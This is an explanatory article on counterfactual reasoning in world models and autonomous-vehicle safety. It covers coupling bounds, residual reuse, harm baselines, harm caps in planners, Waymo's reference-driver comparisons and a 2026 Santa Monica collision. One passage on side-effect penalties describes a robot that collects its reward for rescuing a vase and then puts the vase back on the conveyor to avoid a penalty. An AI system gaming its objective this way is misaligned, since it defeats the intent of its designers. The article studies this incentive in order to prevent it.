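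Oberst and Sontag tested the method on a simulated hospital ward. They generated 1,000 histories of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hid blood glucose and diabetes from the model. They used the model to train a new treatment policy. This policy scored higher than the original one in standard estimates from the histories, although it was worse. The average counterfactual estimate was similarly inflated.

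The individual counterfactuals were more useful. In 10% of the histories, the patient died but would most likely have lived under the new policy, according to the model. When Oberst and Sontag examined one of these histories, they found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The prediction of survival was unreliable, but it led them to a record that exposed the error.

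### Calculating the whole range

Researchers can calculate the highest and lowest answers that any coupling allows, instead of choosing one coupling. Haugh and Singal (2022) do this for systems with hidden states in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*. Their example is a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans. A court wants to know the probability that she would have survived with regular scans.

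Their method first draws 100 possible courses of the disease that fit her medical record. It then searches the possible couplings for the one that gives the highest probability of survival and the one that gives the lowest. The true answer lies between these two probabilities if the model's probabilities are correct and there are enough draws. Even with seven hidden states, the full problem could have more than 10⁴¹ variables. Ruling out impossible changes, such as a return from death, reduced this to 16,124, and ten time periods then took about two hours to solve.

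Medical knowledge can narrow the range. If doctors are confident that detecting a cancer earlier never makes it worse, for instance, the search can exclude couplings that violate this. Counterfactual stability is not always a good substitute for such knowledge. Haugh and Singal give an example with three outcomes, in which treatment leaves the probability of the worst at 20%, lowers that of the middle one from 30% to 20%, and raises that of the best from 50% to 60%. If an untreated patient had the middle outcome, stability allows that treatment would have given this patient the worst one, even if doctors know that the treatment harms nobody. Haugh and Singal also show that Gumbel-max is only one of several models that satisfy stability, so choosing it requires a further assumption.

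Where the full state is observed and there is no confounding, the range has a simple formula. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive it along with versions that include extra assumptions. Let p be the probability of the observed outcome under the action taken, and r the probability of some other outcome under the alternative. Without extra assumptions, the probability that the alternative would have led to that other outcome lies between

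max(0, (r − (1 − p)) / p) and min(1, r / p)

For a crash, the lower limit on the probability that the alternative would have avoided it becomes

1 − (crash risk of the alternative) / (crash risk of the action taken)

or zero if the alternative was riskier. In the car example, this gives 1 − 10/30, or 67%, for swerving after a braking crash. If the alternative had one tenth of the risk, it would have avoided the crash with a probability of at least 90%, whatever the coupling. An investigator can therefore sometimes reach a firm conclusion without settling the coupling, provided the risks apply to the situation in question.

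In other cases, the range is too wide to be useful. Lally and colleagues give a small example in which an outcome has a probability of 60% under the alternative. The formula allows any answer from 0 to 100%, while a Gumbel-max model returns 65%. They consider 65% implausible because the same outcome was possible under the action taken but did not occur. They therefore assume that failing to observe a possible outcome cannot make it more likely in the counterfactual. Together with counterfactual stability and a matching assumption for the observed outcome, this narrows the range to exactly 60%. Users can drop these assumptions, none of which can be tested on ordinary records.

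The width of the range also depends on how random the system is. In a simulated grid with little randomness, the upper and lower limits were 0.10 apart on average, compared with 0.65 in a more random version. Adding the assumptions reduced these gaps only to 0.08 and 0.55.

Lally and colleagues also used the limits to plan, choosing the actions with the best worst-case result. In the more random grid, their policy had an average worst-case score of −81, compared with −230 for a policy based on Gumbel-max. We would expect some advantage, since only their policy was optimised for the worst case. Their policy also tended to repeat the recorded actions when it could not guarantee an improvement. The method requires exact transition probabilities, which a learned model rarely has. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the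 limits to cover uncertainty about these probabilities.

Applied to the car, the different assumptions give the following values of q:

| Assumption | Events in which swerving crashes and braking does not | Can outcome records test it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 10% | nothing to test |
| Monotonicity | 0% | no |
| Gumbel-max, two outcomes | 0% | no |
| Gumbel-max, three outcomes | 5% | no |
| Independent grip and traffic | 7% | no, but measurements of grip and traffic can |

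### Reusing the prediction error

For quantities such as position or angle, physics can sometimes supply the coupling. *Counterfactual World Models* examines a rule called residual reuse:

estimated outcome under a' = observed outcome + μ(a') − μ(a)

where μ(a) is the average outcome that an ordinary world model predicts for action a. The rule keeps the error the model made in the observed event, called the residual, and adds it to the prediction for the other action. It needs no further training and no explicit inference of the disturbance.

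In the earlier boat example, the average outcome is 30 m east of the line for holding course and 30 m west for steering. Suppose the boat held its course in the current and ended up 60 m east. The estimate for steering is 60 − 30 − 30 = 0, which correctly puts the boat on its line. The world model alone would still predict 30 m west.

To find the error of the rule, let Δ = Y(a') − Y(a) be the individual effect, which is the change that switching actions would make in one event. An accurate world model supplies the average of this effect, written E[Δ], so

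estimate − true outcome = Y(a) + E[Δ] − Y(a') = E[Δ] − Δ

The mean squared error is the average of (Δ − E[Δ])², which is the variance of the individual effect. It is zero only if switching actions makes the same difference in every hidden situation. In the boat example, steering moves the boat 60 m west with or without the current.

Without the observed outcome, the best prediction is the average μ(a'), and its mean squared error is the variance of Y(a'). Dividing the first error by the second gives

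error ratio = Var(Δ) / Var(Y(a'))

A ratio below 1 means residual reuse improves on the world model alone. In the example with U, the ratio is 0 if Y(a') = U. If Y(a') = 1 − U, then Δ = 1 − 2U and the ratio is 4.

The rule works well for two ways of braking. If the car brakes at once and hits the obstacle at 8.8 m/s, residual reuse estimates that braking 0.2 s later would have meant hitting it at 9.1 m/s. The correct figure is 9.8 m/s, and the average that ignores the observed outcome is 2.9 m/s. The error ratio is about 0.01. But the rule makes no sense for a yes-or-no outcome with separate causes. If a crash counts as 1 and the car swerved and crashed, the estimate for braking is 1 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.2, or a crash probability of 120%.

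### Why short intervals help

A real current varies from place to place, so its effect depends slightly on where the boat goes. Over a short interval h, the boat's new position is

old position + h × (velocity from the engine) + h × (velocity from the current) + a remainder of order h²

The current's main contribution is the same for both headings, so it cancels when one outcome is subtracted from the other. The rest of the current's effect arises because the two headings take the boat into different water. After time h, the two possible positions are a distance proportional to h apart, so the currents there differ by an amount roughly proportional to h. Over time h, this difference in current moves the boat by an amount proportional to h².

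The squared error is therefore proportional to h⁴, while the variance caused by the current is proportional to h². Their ratio is proportional to h², so halving the interval cuts the ratio to about a quarter. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that, for short intervals and in the worst case, no method can do substantially better if it has only the exact outcome distributions for every action and one observed outcome.

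The result requires the action and the disturbance to act as separate forces. A worn motor that delivers only part of each command violates this condition. Suppose the command is a and the outcome is a(1 + ε), where ε is the hidden fault with variance σ². Then

Var(Δ) = (a' − a)²σ² and Var(Y(a')) = a'²σ²

If a and a' are drawn independently from a range centred on zero, the average of (a' − a)² is twice the average of a'². The overall error ratio is therefore 2, and shortening the interval does not reduce it. The ratio can be much lower when the two commands are similar. It is about 0.008 when a' is 10% larger than a, but 4 when a' is the reverse of a.

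If engineers knew that the fault multiplied the command, they could correct for it by dividing the residual by the old command and multiplying by the new one. The same correction would be wrong for a current. Engineers may see signs of a multiplying fault in ordinary records, because it makes outcomes vary more under larger commands. But equal variation does not show that reusing the residual is safe, since U and 1 − U vary equally. To show that reuse is safe, engineers need paired trials, a reliable simulator or knowledge of where the disturbance enters the system.

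### Results in simulators

The main experiments in *Counterfactual World Models* simulated a robot hand, a ball and cup, a reaching robot arm, a container of liquid and an underwater vehicle. Each movement had a hidden disturbance, such as an offset in a motor's target position. The disturbances were large enough that, without information about them, even a perfect simulator could explain only about half of the variation in outcomes.

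The world models were trained on 8,000 recorded episodes per environment, without any counterfactual outcomes, and used image encoders trained elsewhere. A separate network converted the image features into physical quantities such as joint angles, and the residual was added to these. For all the main environments except the underwater vehicle, the table shows R², the share of variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that each method explained.

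| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Residual reuse | 85.6–95.7% |
| Same world model without the outcome | 38.1–45.6% |
| True simulator without the outcome | 49.1–51.1% |
| Copying the observed outcome | 6.7–43.5% |
| Residual reuse with an outcome from a different disturbance | −14.6 to 6.3% |

A negative R² means the predictions are worse than guessing the same average every time. In the last row, the rule failed when it received an outcome caused by another disturbance, which shows that the gain came from information about the particular event.

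The underwater vehicle needed more data. Residual reuse reached 70.7–74.2% with the standard amount of data across two types of encoder, and 90.1–93.5% with 16 times as much. The true simulator without the outcome reached 51.8%. The remaining error came mostly from the learned model, which more data can improve.

The next test was hindsight planning, in which a planner must find the action that would have reached a goal in the event just observed. The goal was always a position that some other action would have reached under the same disturbance. The planner chose one command, and the simulator replayed the event with it. Planners using residual reuse succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 9–25% for planners using the same world models without the outcome. A planner with the true simulator but no outcome succeeded in only 14–23%. Knowing the outcome therefore helped more in this task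 than knowing the exact physics. A planner that knew both the physics and the disturbance succeeded every time.

The benefit for later actions depended on whether the disturbance persisted. With a constant fault, residual reuse raised success over three consecutive movements from 4–25% to 11–51%. When each movement had a new disturbance, success changed by −4 to +6 percentage points. With no disturbance, residual reuse lowered success by 4–15 points because the planner carried over prediction errors that did not apply to the next movement.

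### Where residual reuse fails

When a motor fault multiplied the command, the error ratio was 2.01 for the robot hand and 1.97 for the ball and cup, matching the prediction of about 2. For the hand, R² fell to between −12.8% and −11.8%, while the same world models reached 41–42% without the outcome. More training data would not solve this, because the rule fails even when the predicted averages are exact.

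The choice of measurement can also cause failure. For the underwater vehicle, the error ratio was zero for the sine of the pitch angle but 1.67 for its cosine. When the vehicle is nearly level, the cosine is almost the same whether the nose points slightly up or down. The residual therefore doesn't contain the direction of the disturbance, which the planner needs to predict the outcome of another action.

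Residual reuse is also unsuitable for raw images, for a related reason. In a test with a boat in a uniform current, it was exact for position but had an error ratio of 2.13 for pixels. Adding the difference between two average images to the observed image left a dark mark and a blurred copy instead of moving the boat. A model that predicts video would have to extract positions or similar quantities before reusing residuals.

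The scale of the disturbance also matters. When the boat's alternative headings took it to places about one boat length apart, the ratio was 0.08 for eddies five boat lengths across and 0.49 for eddies 1.25 boat lengths across. Currents that changed quickly over time added little error, because the boat met them at the same moments on every heading.

Contacts are the most serious limitation for safety. In one simulator, a hidden disturbance determined whether a pusher touched a block. The error after a missed push is little help in predicting how the block would have moved had the pusher hit it. Even with exact averages from the simulator, residual reuse had R² values of 5.6%, −15.5% and −44.4% for three measures of the block's velocity, while predictions made without using the outcome reached 20–39%.

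Residual reuse is least reliable when objects make contact, so it is least reliable for predicting a collision, the outcome an accident investigator most wants to know. It may still help estimate where a vehicle would have been shortly before a possible impact. Yang and colleagues propose replacing the average difference μ(a') − μ(a) with a difference simulated in the inferred hidden situation. A model that does this could predict that one push would hit the block and another would miss it, but only if it had inferred the right situation and learned how contacts work.

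## Choosing the baseline and defining harm

Whether the car's action did harm depends on the baseline action the investigator compares it with. Without a baseline, even an investigator who knew exactly where every action would have led could not tell. Someone has to choose the baseline, because neither the data nor the physics determines it.

### Candidate baselines for the car

The car in the running example approaches an obstacle at 15 m/s with 25 m to go. Braking at once carries a 30% risk of a crash and swerving a 10% risk, and every crash counts equally. An engineer could compare these two actions with any of the following:

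- **The current plan.** This is what the car will do if the planner changes nothing. It could be braking or swerving, depending on what the planner chose a moment ago.
- **Doing nothing.** A moving car has no neutral action. If "nothing" means leaving the pedals and the steering wheel as they are, the car always hits the obstacle at 15 m/s.
- **A safe stop.** Engineers often give automated vehicles the fallback of stopping in their lane. Here that is the same as braking, so the "safe" stop ends in a crash 30% of the time.
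- **A reference human driver.** An attentive driver might approach at the same 15 m/s and brake one second after the obstacle comes into view. That leaves 10 m for braking, and the driver hits the obstacle at 8.2 m/s with good grip or 12.9 m/s on a slippery road. A careful driver might approach at 9 m/s because the view ahead is poor. With the same reaction time, this driver has 16 m left and stops on either surface.

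In the table, an action harms if it ends in a crash where the baseline would not have.

| Baseline | Crash risk of baseline | Change in risk if the car brakes | Braking harms in | Change in risk if the car swerves | Swerving harms in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100% | −70 points | 0% | −90 points | 0% |
| Brake (current plan or safe stop) | 30% | 0 | 0% | −20 points | 7% |
| Swerve (current plan) | 10% | +20 points | 27% | 0 | 0% |
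| Attentive human at 15 m/s | 100% | −70 points | 0% | −90 points | 0% |
| Careful human at 9 m/s | 0% | +30 points | 30% | +10 points | 10% |

Swerving is a large benefit when the baseline is the attentive driver and a harm when the baseline is the careful one, even though the car, the road and the traffic are the same.

The baseline does not affect which action has the best average score, because subtracting it changes every candidate's score by the same amount. Swerving is 20 points safer than braking in every row, so a planner that only maximises expected advantage would choose swerving whatever the baseline. The baseline matters when engineers limit how often an action may do harm, or when someone judges the action afterwards.

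Unlike the other baselines, the careful driver is no use for choosing between braking and swerving, because a car already travelling at 15 m/s cannot go back and approach more slowly. The comparison is useful for judging the design that brought the car there at that speed.

### Three baselines from research on side effects

Researchers who want machines to avoid unwanted side effects have run into the same problem. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, measures how easily a machine in state s can reach another state s̃:

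R(s̃; s) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the machine needs and γ is between 0 and 1. The value is 1 if the machine is already in s̃, falls as N increases, and is 0 if the machine can never reach s̃. The machine receives a penalty for states that are harder to reach than they would have been under the baseline. Breaking a vase brings a large penalty because the machine can then never reach a state in which the vase is whole.

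The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the machine began. Measuring harm against this baseline penalises changes the machine did not cause, which gives the machine a reason to prevent them. For example, a robot in a restaurant might stop a customer from eating, because nobody can restore the meal afterwards.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the machine had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, the customer's meal no longer counts against the robot, but the robot can have a reason to undo its own work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would be broken if the robot had done nothing, so a penalty on every difference from the baseline also penalizes the intact vase. The robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to remove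 that difference.

Stepwise inaction removes this incentive by resetting the baseline at every step to what would happen if the machine did nothing from the state it has just reached. Once the vase is safe, the rescue no longer counts as a difference. But the machine's past mistakes no longer count either, so it has no reason to undo them. The comparison also misses delayed effects unless the machine simulates the consequences of inaction further ahead.

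All three baselines also need a safe way of doing nothing, which the car lacks. Stepwise inaction would also miss the harm from an earlier mistake by the car. Suppose the car sped up from 9 m/s to 15 m/s just before the obstacle came into view. An inaction baseline that began before it sped up would show the damage, because the car could have stopped at 9 m/s. A stepwise baseline starts from 15 m/s when the obstacle appears, so braking looks harmless. A comparison with an imaginary human driver also misses the damage if the human takes over only when the danger becomes visible.

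### Advantage, regret and probability of harm

Let J(e, a) be the score of action a in hidden situation e, with −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The expected advantage of swerving over braking is the average of J(e, swerve) − J(e, brake), which is 0.20.

Regret compares an action with the best action for the situation instead of with a baseline. In the car example, only 3% of situations end in a crash whichever action the car takes. Braking therefore has an average regret of 0.27 and swerving one of 0.07. After an event, Yang and colleagues calculate regret over the hidden situations that could have produced the observed outcome:

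regret = max over a' of E[J(e, a') − J(e, a)]

where a is the action the machine took. Regret is never negative, because a is one of the options for a'. They use it to separate failures caused by the choice of action, where regret is positive, from failures that no action could have avoided, where it is zero. Positive regret does not mean that the choice was a mistake, though. If the car swerves and hits a hidden vehicle, regret is 0.7, even though swerving was the better choice.

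The probability of harm is the share of hidden situations in which an action does worse than the baseline by more than a stated margin δ:

P(J(e, a) − J(e, b) < −δ)

where b is the baseline action. The margin can decide the result. If the score is the impact speed with a minus sign, braking 0.2 s later makes the impact 0.95 m/s faster in the 30% of situations with low grip. The probability of harm is 30% with a margin of 0.5 m/s and zero with a margin of 1 m/s.

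Unlike expected advantage, this quantity depends on the coupling, so a planner has to run both actions in the same hidden situations. If it drew situations separately for each action, with a margin of 1 m/s, it would estimate that braking later does harm in 21% of comparisons, when the true figure is zero. Separate draws can also understate harm. They would give 7% for swerving even if the true share were 10%.

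### Two definitions of harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines an action's harm as how much worse its outcome is than the outcome a default action would have had in the same event. If the default action would have turned out just as badly, there is no harm. With braking as the default, swerving has an expected harm of 0.07 and an expected benefit of 0.27. Its expected advantage is the difference, 0.20.

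Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use causes instead. They replace the default action with a default level of well-being. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when some alternative would have allowed a better one. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three researchers, spells out what "causes" means. Action a, rather than a', caused outcome o, rather than o', if three conditions hold:

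1. The machine took action a, and o happened.
2. Switching to a' would have produced o', possibly while some other variables keep the values they actually had.
3. No part of a meets the first two conditions alone.

The two definitions differ because of the word "possibly" in the second condition. *Counterfactual harm* gives the example of a soldier who is drowning while an officer decides whether to swim out to him. One gunman will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts the rescue, and another will if he does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second gunman kills the soldier.

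If we compare outcomes, the officer did no harm, because the soldier would have died either way. The causal definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the first gunman did not fire. The soldier would then have lived if the officer had attempted the rescue, so the officer's inaction caused the death and counts as harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson consider this verdict wrong and think the officer merely failed to help.

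They make a similar objection with Alice, who does not give Bob her golf clubs. The causal definition considers every alternative, including giving him the clubs, so it can count her decision as a harm. Beckers and colleagues could avoid this by setting the default level at Bob's life without the clubs. But they cannot set the soldier's default level at death, because then the second gunman would not have harmed him.

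The definitions also give different results for the car. In 3% of situations, it swerves into a hidden vehicle on a slippery road where braking would also have ended in a crash. Comparing outcomes gives no harm, since there is a crash either way. But the car did not hit the obstacle. If the model has a variable for that collision, the causal definition allows it to be held at "no" while the action is changed to braking, which then avoids any crash. Swerving therefore caused the crash, and this counts as harm provided the default level is an uninjured state. Under the causal definition, swerving does harm in all 10% of situations where it ends in a crash, against 7% when outcomes are compared.

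A planner can calculate the 7% directly from paired rollouts. To apply the causal definition, engineers must also agree on which intermediate events the model should represent, because a model without a variable for hitting the obstacle would produce a different result.

Some of the disagreement disappears if engineers keep a separate score for each person. The people in the hidden vehicle are hit in 10% of situations if the car swerves and never if it brakes. Under both definitions, swerving harms them whenever it hits them. A single crash score hides this harm because, on a slippery road, it counts hitting the obstacle the same as hitting their vehicle.

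### A cap on the probability of harm

Yang and colleagues build the comparison of outcomes into WhatIf's planner. It chooses the action a that maximises

E[J(e, a) − J(e, b)] − λU(a), subject to P(J(e, a) − J(e, b) < −δ) ≤ ε

where b is the current plan, U is the disagreement among copies of the model, λ is the weight on that disagreement, and ε is the cap.

Suppose the copies agree, the cap is 5% and the car is already braking. Swerving would reduce the crash risk from 30% to 10%, but it harms in 7% of situations, so the planner rejects it. The outcome depends on the plan from which the car starts:

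| Current plan | Choice under a 5% cap | Crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | swerve | 10% |
| Brake | keep braking | 30% |
| Swerve | keep swerving | 10% |

A car with no plan to avoid the obstacle ends up safer than one that has already begun to brake. The first car's baseline is to do nothing, which is so bad that no alternative counts as harmful by comparison, so the planner is free to choose the best one.

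The argument for the cap is about who bears the risk. In 100 such situations, swerving would prevent 27 crashes and cause 7 others. The people in those 7 crashes would have been unharmed if the car had kept to its plan. Some of them would be in the next lane, not involved in the original danger and with nothing to gain from the swerve. Many people think a machine should not make an identifiable person worse off to lower the total number of crashes.

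WhatIf's rule only partly serves this purpose, because it uses one score for everyone. A plan that saves two passengers but injures a pedestrian could have a positive advantage, in which case the rule would not count it as harmful. To protect individuals, engineers would have to apply the cap to each person separately. This would make swerving even harder to justify, because swerving harms the people in the next lane in 10% of situations.

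The main argument against the cap is that the baseline always passes, however dangerous it is. So the planner always has a permitted option, but the rule cannot reject a bad plan unless a better one does almost no harm.

The cap also doesn't account for how large the harms are once they exceed the margin. A 5% cap would reject a plan that makes impacts slightly worse in 6% of situations and accept one that kills someone in 4%. And because the baseline moves with every new plan, small harms can add up. Three successive changes that each cause harm in a different 4% of situations would all pass the cap, although together they could cause harm in 12% compared with the original plan.

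Instead of setting a cap, engineers could give harm more weight than benefit. In the car example, swerving would still be the better choice unless a crash it caused counted for more than about 3.9 (27/7) times as much as a crash it prevented. Weighting harm this way makes the moral judgement explicit and lets a large benefit outweigh a small chance of harm.

Under an absolute limit of 15% on each action's crash risk, the planner must reject braking but can choose swerving. Applying the limit requires only an interventional prediction for each action, which doesn't depend on the coupling and which engineers can test in trials. But the limit doesn't account for who bears the risk, and sometimes no action meets it. Combining the 15% limit with a 5% cap leaves the braking car with no permitted action.

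Engineers who want both rules therefore have to decide which takes priority. It seems sensible to check the absolute limit first, because the cap protects people from being made worse off than under the baseline, which helps little if the baseline is itself unacceptable. If the current plan meets the limit, the planner can apply the cap. Otherwise, it should look for the lowest-risk action.

The experiments planned for WhatIf would measure how often changing the plan lowers the score when both plans are run in a simulator with the same random seed, and compare that share with ε. They would also measure the effect of removing the cap. They would not show whether 5% is the right cap or whether the current plan is the right baseline.

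### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Road-safety practice also uses both absolute limits and baselines. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a draft international standard that allows two kinds of safety target. A target can be an upper limit on how often the vehicle behaves dangerously, or a comparison with a reference model, such as a requirement to prevent any accident that a competent and careful human driver could prevent. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, combines the two and calls its reference model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict".

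NIEON represents a driver who is never drunk or tired and never looks away. Its reaction time depends on surprise. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that real traffic often has no clear moment from which to measure reaction time. The model therefore measures it from the first evidence that contradicts the driver's expectations, and the driver responds as this evidence accumulates. According to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the driver then brakes with steadily increasing force up to a maximum.

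This baseline is harder to beat than a real driver for two reasons. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no human population drives this well, since everyone sometimes looks away. Waymo also simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turned out best, as if the modelled driver knew the hidden situation in advance, which no real driver could.

The baseline is easier to beat in another respect. The tests cover only conflicts that another road user starts and that require an urgent response, so the comparison leaves out how the vehicle drove beforehand. Waymo (2022) reported that in simulations of real fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's system prevented 75%. Waymo also reported in that post that, in an earlier study, its system prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing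 down early for a turning vehicle. By Waymo's own evidence, much of the safety benefit comes from driving that this comparison leaves out.

Kusano and colleagues require Waymo's system to match or beat NIEON over groups of similar scenarios. They consider it impractical to require this in every scenario. In January 2026, however, Waymo used a modelled human to defend its car's behaviour in a single collision.

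### The collision in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the collision based partly on video from the school and the car. The taxi had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and was travelling empty at 17 mph (27 km/h). The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane and hurried across the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The taxi braked but hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need to go to hospital.

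Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Waymo says the difference demonstrates its system's safety benefit.

The NTSB's account confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no impact speed, so the other two figures come only from Waymo. Waymo's statement does not name the model or give a range for the 14 mph figure.

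A rough calculation shows how much that figure depends on the human's reaction time. If both drivers brake at a constant 7.85 m/s², as the example car does on a road with good grip, an impact at 14 mph instead of 6 mph means that the human began braking about 0.27 s later. Reacting another 0.1 s later would raise the human's impact speed to 16 mph, and reacting 0.1 s sooner would lower it to 12 mph. All three speeds are well above 6 mph, so Waymo's claim that its car did better than an attentive driver at the same speed is plausible, if its figure for its own car's impact speed is right. An impact at 14 mph would have had more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, because energy rises with the square of the speed.

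The comparison nevertheless takes the 17 mph as given, which critics object to. Philip Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, argues that a careful and competent driver would have allowed for the risk before any child became visible. Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, points out that a child stepping out between cars is normal at school drop-off time. He believes Waymo's claim relies on something like NIEON, which measures the response to a child who has already appeared. He also told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

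The published speeds allow a rough estimate of the effect of a slower approach. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253, so a car that began braking at the same point at √253 ≈ 15.9 mph would have stopped just before reaching the girl. A car traveling at 15 mph, the speed limit in the school zone that the taxi had left about 40 feet (12 m) earlier, would not have touched her. The limit at the point of the collision was 25 mph.

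The same calculation for the modelled human gives √(17² − 14²), or 9.6 mph. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because a slower driver also covers less distance before reacting. A human would therefore have had to approach much more slowly than the taxi did to avoid the collision, so the careful driver is also a demanding baseline.

These figures assume that the girl appears at the same distance from the car. If the car had driven more slowly from the corner onwards, it would have been further away when she stepped out, and she might have crossed before it arrived. The longer the two drivers behave differently, the less of the original event stays fixed. Comparing two ways of approaching a school therefore requires many more assumptions about the girl's behaviour than comparing reactions over one second, although it is closer to what the regulator wants to know.

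That regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 28 January. According to its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of young pedestrians. It also plans to examine how Waymo's system should behave around school zones, whether the system keeps to speed limits and what it does after a collision. The document describes a double-parked SUV rather than a queue of cars. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its account on 3 March.

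Waymo's best-known safety figures use a lower baseline, an average of human drivers that includes drunk and distracted ones. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), the company reports 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than this average, based on more than 220 million miles without a human driver. Because the figure is a difference between rates, it does not depend on any coupling, but it also cannot show whether a better approach would have spared this particular girl.

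In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a reference model that could in principle represent Koopman's careful driver. The company says ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids entering a conflict. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind it. The modelled driver predicts several possible movements of the other vehicle and searches for a good manoeuvre with the cross-entropy method, as many robot planners do. To make the modelled driver more human, the researchers limit how many manoeuvres it can consider and make it take 0.2 s to move its foot between the pedals.

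The driver model was compared with human data on three situations: a car ahead that brakes, an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane, and a car that fails to give way at an intersection. None involved a pedestrian. The model assumes that other road users will follow the rules until there is evidence that they will not. Whether it would slow down beside a queue of cars outside a school therefore depends on whether its programmers have included the possibility of children stepping out between them. To answer NHTSA's question with such a model, Waymo would also have to start the simulation before the girl came into view, for instance when the taxi turned the corner by the school.

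## How model errors distort the choice of action

Harm caps, crash limits and comparisons with a modelled driver all rely on simulated outcomes. If the model gets those outcomes wrong, a planner may choose a worse action and may also underestimate its risk. Errors that shift every action's score equally don't change the ranking, so the dangerous errors are those that differ between actions.

### Errors that grow along a rollout

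Each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction, so earlier errors carry forward. Suppose each step adds 1 mm of error to a gripper's predicted position and multiplies the existing error by a factor L. After H steps, the error in millimetres is

1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1) = (L^H − 1) / (L − 1)

After 30 steps, this comes to 9.6 mm if L is 0.9, 30 mm if L is 1 and 164 mm if L is 1.1, although the one-step error is the same in all three cases. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which models with similar one-step errors led to choices of substantially different quality after five-step rollouts.

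Measured error can grow only modestly as rollouts lengthen, though Zidan and colleagues list compounding errors among the field's persistent challenges. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the return a model predicted for each executed plan with the actual return. Models overestimated the return by 2.05 to 2.19 with ten-step rollouts and, in a different set of models, by 2.41 to 2.56 with 30-step rollouts. Most of the gap was therefore present at ten steps, and the paper attributes it to the way the model estimates value.

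### What the latent state leaves out

A planner can allow for a child behind a parked van only if the latent state keeps the information that indicates a child is likely. Suppose that one parked van in ten stands near a school, and that a child steps out from behind 10% of those vans and 0.1% of the others. If the encoder discards whether a school is nearby, the model has to assign every van the same risk, which is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 1.09%. This prediction is perfectly calibrated across all vans, because children step out from behind 1.09% of them, but it is only about one-ninth of the true risk near a school.

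In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) discuss a pedestrian hidden from a car turning left across traffic. They argue, without an experiment, that better calibration cannot recover a hazard the model does not represent.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) distinguishes two versions of the problem. In an estimation gap, the model cannot detect something that is already going wrong, such as an object overheating in front of an ordinary camera. In a prediction gap, the model can detect a spill once it happens but cannot predict it, because the camera does not show whether the bottle is full. A thermal camera could close the first gap. The child behind the van is an example of the second, for which the planner needs a realistic probability.

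### Contacts that the model averages away

Small differences in a push can decide whether a gripper hits a block or misses it. Suppose a hidden offset makes a hit and a miss equally likely, and a hit moves the block 10 cm. A model that minimises squared error will predict that the block moves 5 cm, which never happens. If the goal is to move the block 5 cm, a planner using this model will favour this push, although it always leaves the block 5 cm from the target.

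Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, derive a more general form of this effect. They compare the predicted differences between actions with the true ones. If g is the size of the predicted differences relative to the true ones, and c is the cosine of the angle between them, the normalised error is

Q = 1 + g² − 2gc

For a given positive c, squared error is smallest when g = c. If c is 0.5, the model with the lowest error therefore predicts effects at half their true size, and a planner using it will underestimate the difference between a gentle push and a hard one.

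In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated arm on two versions of a task, pushing a block onto a target and reaching for a point with no block present. When the training data contained few examples of the necessary actions, collecting more improved decisions in the pushing version but not in the smooth reaching version, where there was little to improve. This suggests that contacts need better data coverage, although the experiment did not measure smoothing itself.

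### Actions the training data do not cover

Kim and colleagues also varied how often the training data departed from a default action. They measured regret on a scale where the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. Across four tasks, an ordinary world model had an average regret of 0.13 when 25% of the training clips showed other actions, 0.26 when 5% did and 0.69 when 0.5% did.

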